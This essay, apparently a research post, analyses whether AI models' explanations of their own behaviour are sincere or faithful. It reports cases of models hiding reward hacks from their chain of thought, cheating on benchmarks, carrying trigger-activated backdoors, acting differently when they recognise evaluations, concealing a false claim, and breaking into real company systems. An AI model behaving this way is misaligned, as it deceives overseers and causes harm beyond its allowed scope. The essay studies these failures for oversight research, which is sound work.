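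A model's sincerity can also depend on who is asking. One agent noticed that it had posted a false claim, left it up because the claim was useful, and admitted this only to the person it worked for. A model can tell its supervisor everything and still keep secrets from other people, as long as it knows who its supervisor is.

Training can also remove reasons from what a model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The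 share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

The number of hacks that the model openly discussed fell by much less than the 61% figure might suggest. If there were 100 hacks at the start, and the 26% increase means that there were 126 at the end, openly discussed hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or by 10%, and silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. The model seems to have used far fewer telltale words even when it still discussed a hack.

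These figures don't show whether the model lost causal faithfulness, sincerity or neither. It may have known that it was hacking and left this out of its reasoning. It may have stopped representing the shortcut as a hack, in which case its account could be sincere but false. Or it may have reasoned the same way without writing it down, which would make the text less complete without making any statement in it false. A chain of thought isn't addressed to anyone, so leaving something out of it isn't necessarily a denial. Google's figures describe what the model wrote while working, so to find out whether it was still sincere, researchers would need to ask it afterwards whether it had taken a shortcut and compare its answers with other evidence of what it knew.

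Asking a model a separate question about its answer can sometimes reveal deception. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026), models rated how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. They tended to rate their deceptive answers as firmly defensible but unlikely to be correct. They still rated the answers as unlikely to be correct when shown them in a new conversation, without the instructions that had led to the deception.

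A monitor could use these ratings to detect deception. The researchers measured how well this works with AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The monitor scored up to 0.99 when a prompt had told the model to give false answers, which isn't surprising, because the model had just read that its answer should be false. Its score of up to 0.89 on deception that nobody had requested is more informative.

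The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a female name. These models rated their false answers as likely to be correct. They may believe the answers, or training may have taught them to support one false statement with another. The test questions were also about facts and ethical choices, not the models' reasons. But the method could help interpret the experiment with Alice and Carol. A researcher could show a new copy of the agent the same messages and ask how likely it is that Carol is well prepared for the other task.

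Tests may also overstate how sincere a model is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers believe and behave differently in them. A model could learn to disclose its reasons when a task looks like a test but withhold them in ordinary use.

### Questions nobody asks

Even a fully sincere model can't help if nobody asks it anything. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude had broken into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. OpenAI's models had been misbehaving on the company's own servers for two months before they attacked Hugging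 Face. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, OpenAI didn't know about the misbehavior for most of that time.

A developer could ask a standard question after every task, such as "Did you do anything I might object to?" This would have helped with OpenAI's models if they had been sincere and had recognised their behaviour as objectionable. It might not have helped with Claude. Claude had read in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it could have sincerely answered that it had broken into a practice target, as instructed. Someone would have had to ask whether it had seen any sign that the target was real.

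A supervisor can ask a more specific question only if she has already thought of the problem. She knows that security holes exist, so she can ask whether a model left one in a program. If a model did something harmful that she has no concept of, she could ask only in general terms. The model would then have to judge what she would want to know, and it might judge badly even if it were sincere.

An overseer may be unable to act on a model's explanation if nobody can check it. Suppose a model says that it rejected a chip design because the chip would overheat, and nobody can check the calculation. Even if she knows the model is sincere, she knows only that it believes this was its reason, not that the chip would overheat. If she doesn't know whether it is sincere, she can't rule out sabotage either, because a saboteur would give the same explanation.

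### Five cases

If a supervisor asks a model "Why did you do that?", a fully sincere answer includes everything relevant that the model believes about the causes of its behaviour, while a fully faithful answer includes everything relevant that is true about them.

| Case | Would a sincere explanation expose it? | Would a faithful explanation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed plan: a model leaves a security hole so that it can use it later | Yes | Yes |
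| Recognised reward hack: a model knowingly writes code that only passes the tests | Yes | Yes |
| Unnoticed bias: gender affects a model's choice between job applicants | No | Yes |
| Motivated reasoning: an agent persuades itself that the task it wants suits its employee | Only if the agent still knows its motive | Yes |
| Honest error: a model mistakes a real company for a fictional one and attacks it | Not by itself | Not by itself |

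Either faithfulness or sincerity would expose the concealed plan, but sincerity might be more practical to train here, because a trainer can't delete a plan the way they can delete a line in the prompt.

A **recognised reward hack** is easier to check, because a supervisor can often confirm the model's report by reading the code. Such reports would be useful even from the best current models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, on which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. An agent with 50 opportunities to cheat every day would cheat about twice in five days at the first rate and about twice a day at the second.

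Unnoticed bias is the clearest reason to want explanations that are faithful as well as sincere. A model that sincerely believes it compared only the applicants' skills will give that explanation, however carefully anyone questions it. Rerunning the question with the applicants' genders swapped can reveal the bias, as it did for GPT-3.5.

Sincerity helps with **motivated reasoning** as long as the agent still remembers its motive. A sincere agent that knows it wants to avoid Bob would have to say so, even if it has come to believe its claims about Carol's skills. If it has forgotten the motive, only a faithful explanation would mention Bob.

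An experiment by Taraz and colleagues shows how to check for the motive without relying on the agent. A colleague called George asks Alice whether she is free at 4 pm, the only time Bob can meet. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol said Alice couldn't take Bob's task because of her appointment with George, as though the appointment couldn't be moved. In a control without Alice's wish to avoid Bob, agents usually suggested moving it. So the wish to avoid Bob changed what the agents said, whatever they believed.

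One example of an **honest error** is from a security test in May 2026, in which Google's Gemini had to obtain information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, the model broke into real services in three runs. Google said that Gemini stopped each time after it realised the services were real, and didn't count the incidents as misalignment. If Google is right, Gemini could have sincerely and faithfully explained that it was attacking the company named in its instructions. That explanation would help only a reader who knew that a real company had the same name.

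According to Google, Gemini stopped when it recognised the evidence, while the agents in the UK's report explained such evidence away. A supervisor who reads only "I believed it was a simulation" can't tell these cases apart. She would need to ask what evidence the model saw and how it responded. A sincere model could still tell her if it remembered having the doubt.

### When a faithful explanation doesn't help

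Faithfulness exposes more of these cases than sincerity does, but faithful explanations can take too long for a person to read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. If each had come with a faithful explanation that took one minute to read, one person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read them all. An AI system can do the reading, but then the supervisor relies on it to identify what matters.

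Whoever shortens an explanation has to choose which details to leave out. Suppose a model weighs 20 facts about each job applicant, and gender decides the outcome in 1 case out of 50. In the other 49 cases, a faithful explanation could reasonably omit gender. A supervisor who reads 20 randomly chosen explanations would then have a $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$ chance of seeing no mention of it. She would probably miss the bias even though every explanation she read was faithful. She would be more likely to find it by swapping the genders in many applications and checking whether the decisions change.

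An explanation can also give the right cause without revealing why it is dangerous. A model might truthfully say, "I used this library because it made the later steps easier." If those steps include sabotage, the supervisor needs to know what they are, but a faithful explanation of one action may not describe the whole plan unless she asks.

### What outside evaluators ask for

Developers already have to convince outsiders that their models aren't dangerous. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The argument relies on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

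How much a model's word should count depends on what a dangerous model would say. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is hiding harmful aims. If it isn't, it will deny having such aims 99% of the time, and if it is, it will deny them 95% of the time. After a denial, the probability that it is hiding something is

$$\frac{0.05 \cdot 0.95}{0.05 \cdot 0.95 + 0.95 \cdot 0.99} \approx 4.8\%$$

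The denial gives her almost no information. If she had good evidence that the model was sincere, so that a model with harmful aims would deny them only 10% of the time, the denial would lower the probability of harmful aims to about 0.5%. So sincerity would be valuable to an evaluator only if she could verify it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public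 version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For this review, METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. In November, METR published a second review under different terms, on AI systems that automate AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

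Evaluators who want this much access to a company's evidence are unlikely to accept a model's explanations on trust. For sincerity to count in such a review, the developer would have to share its tests of the model's sincerity, including the transcripts in which the model didn't state reasons it knew. The developer would also need evidence that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.
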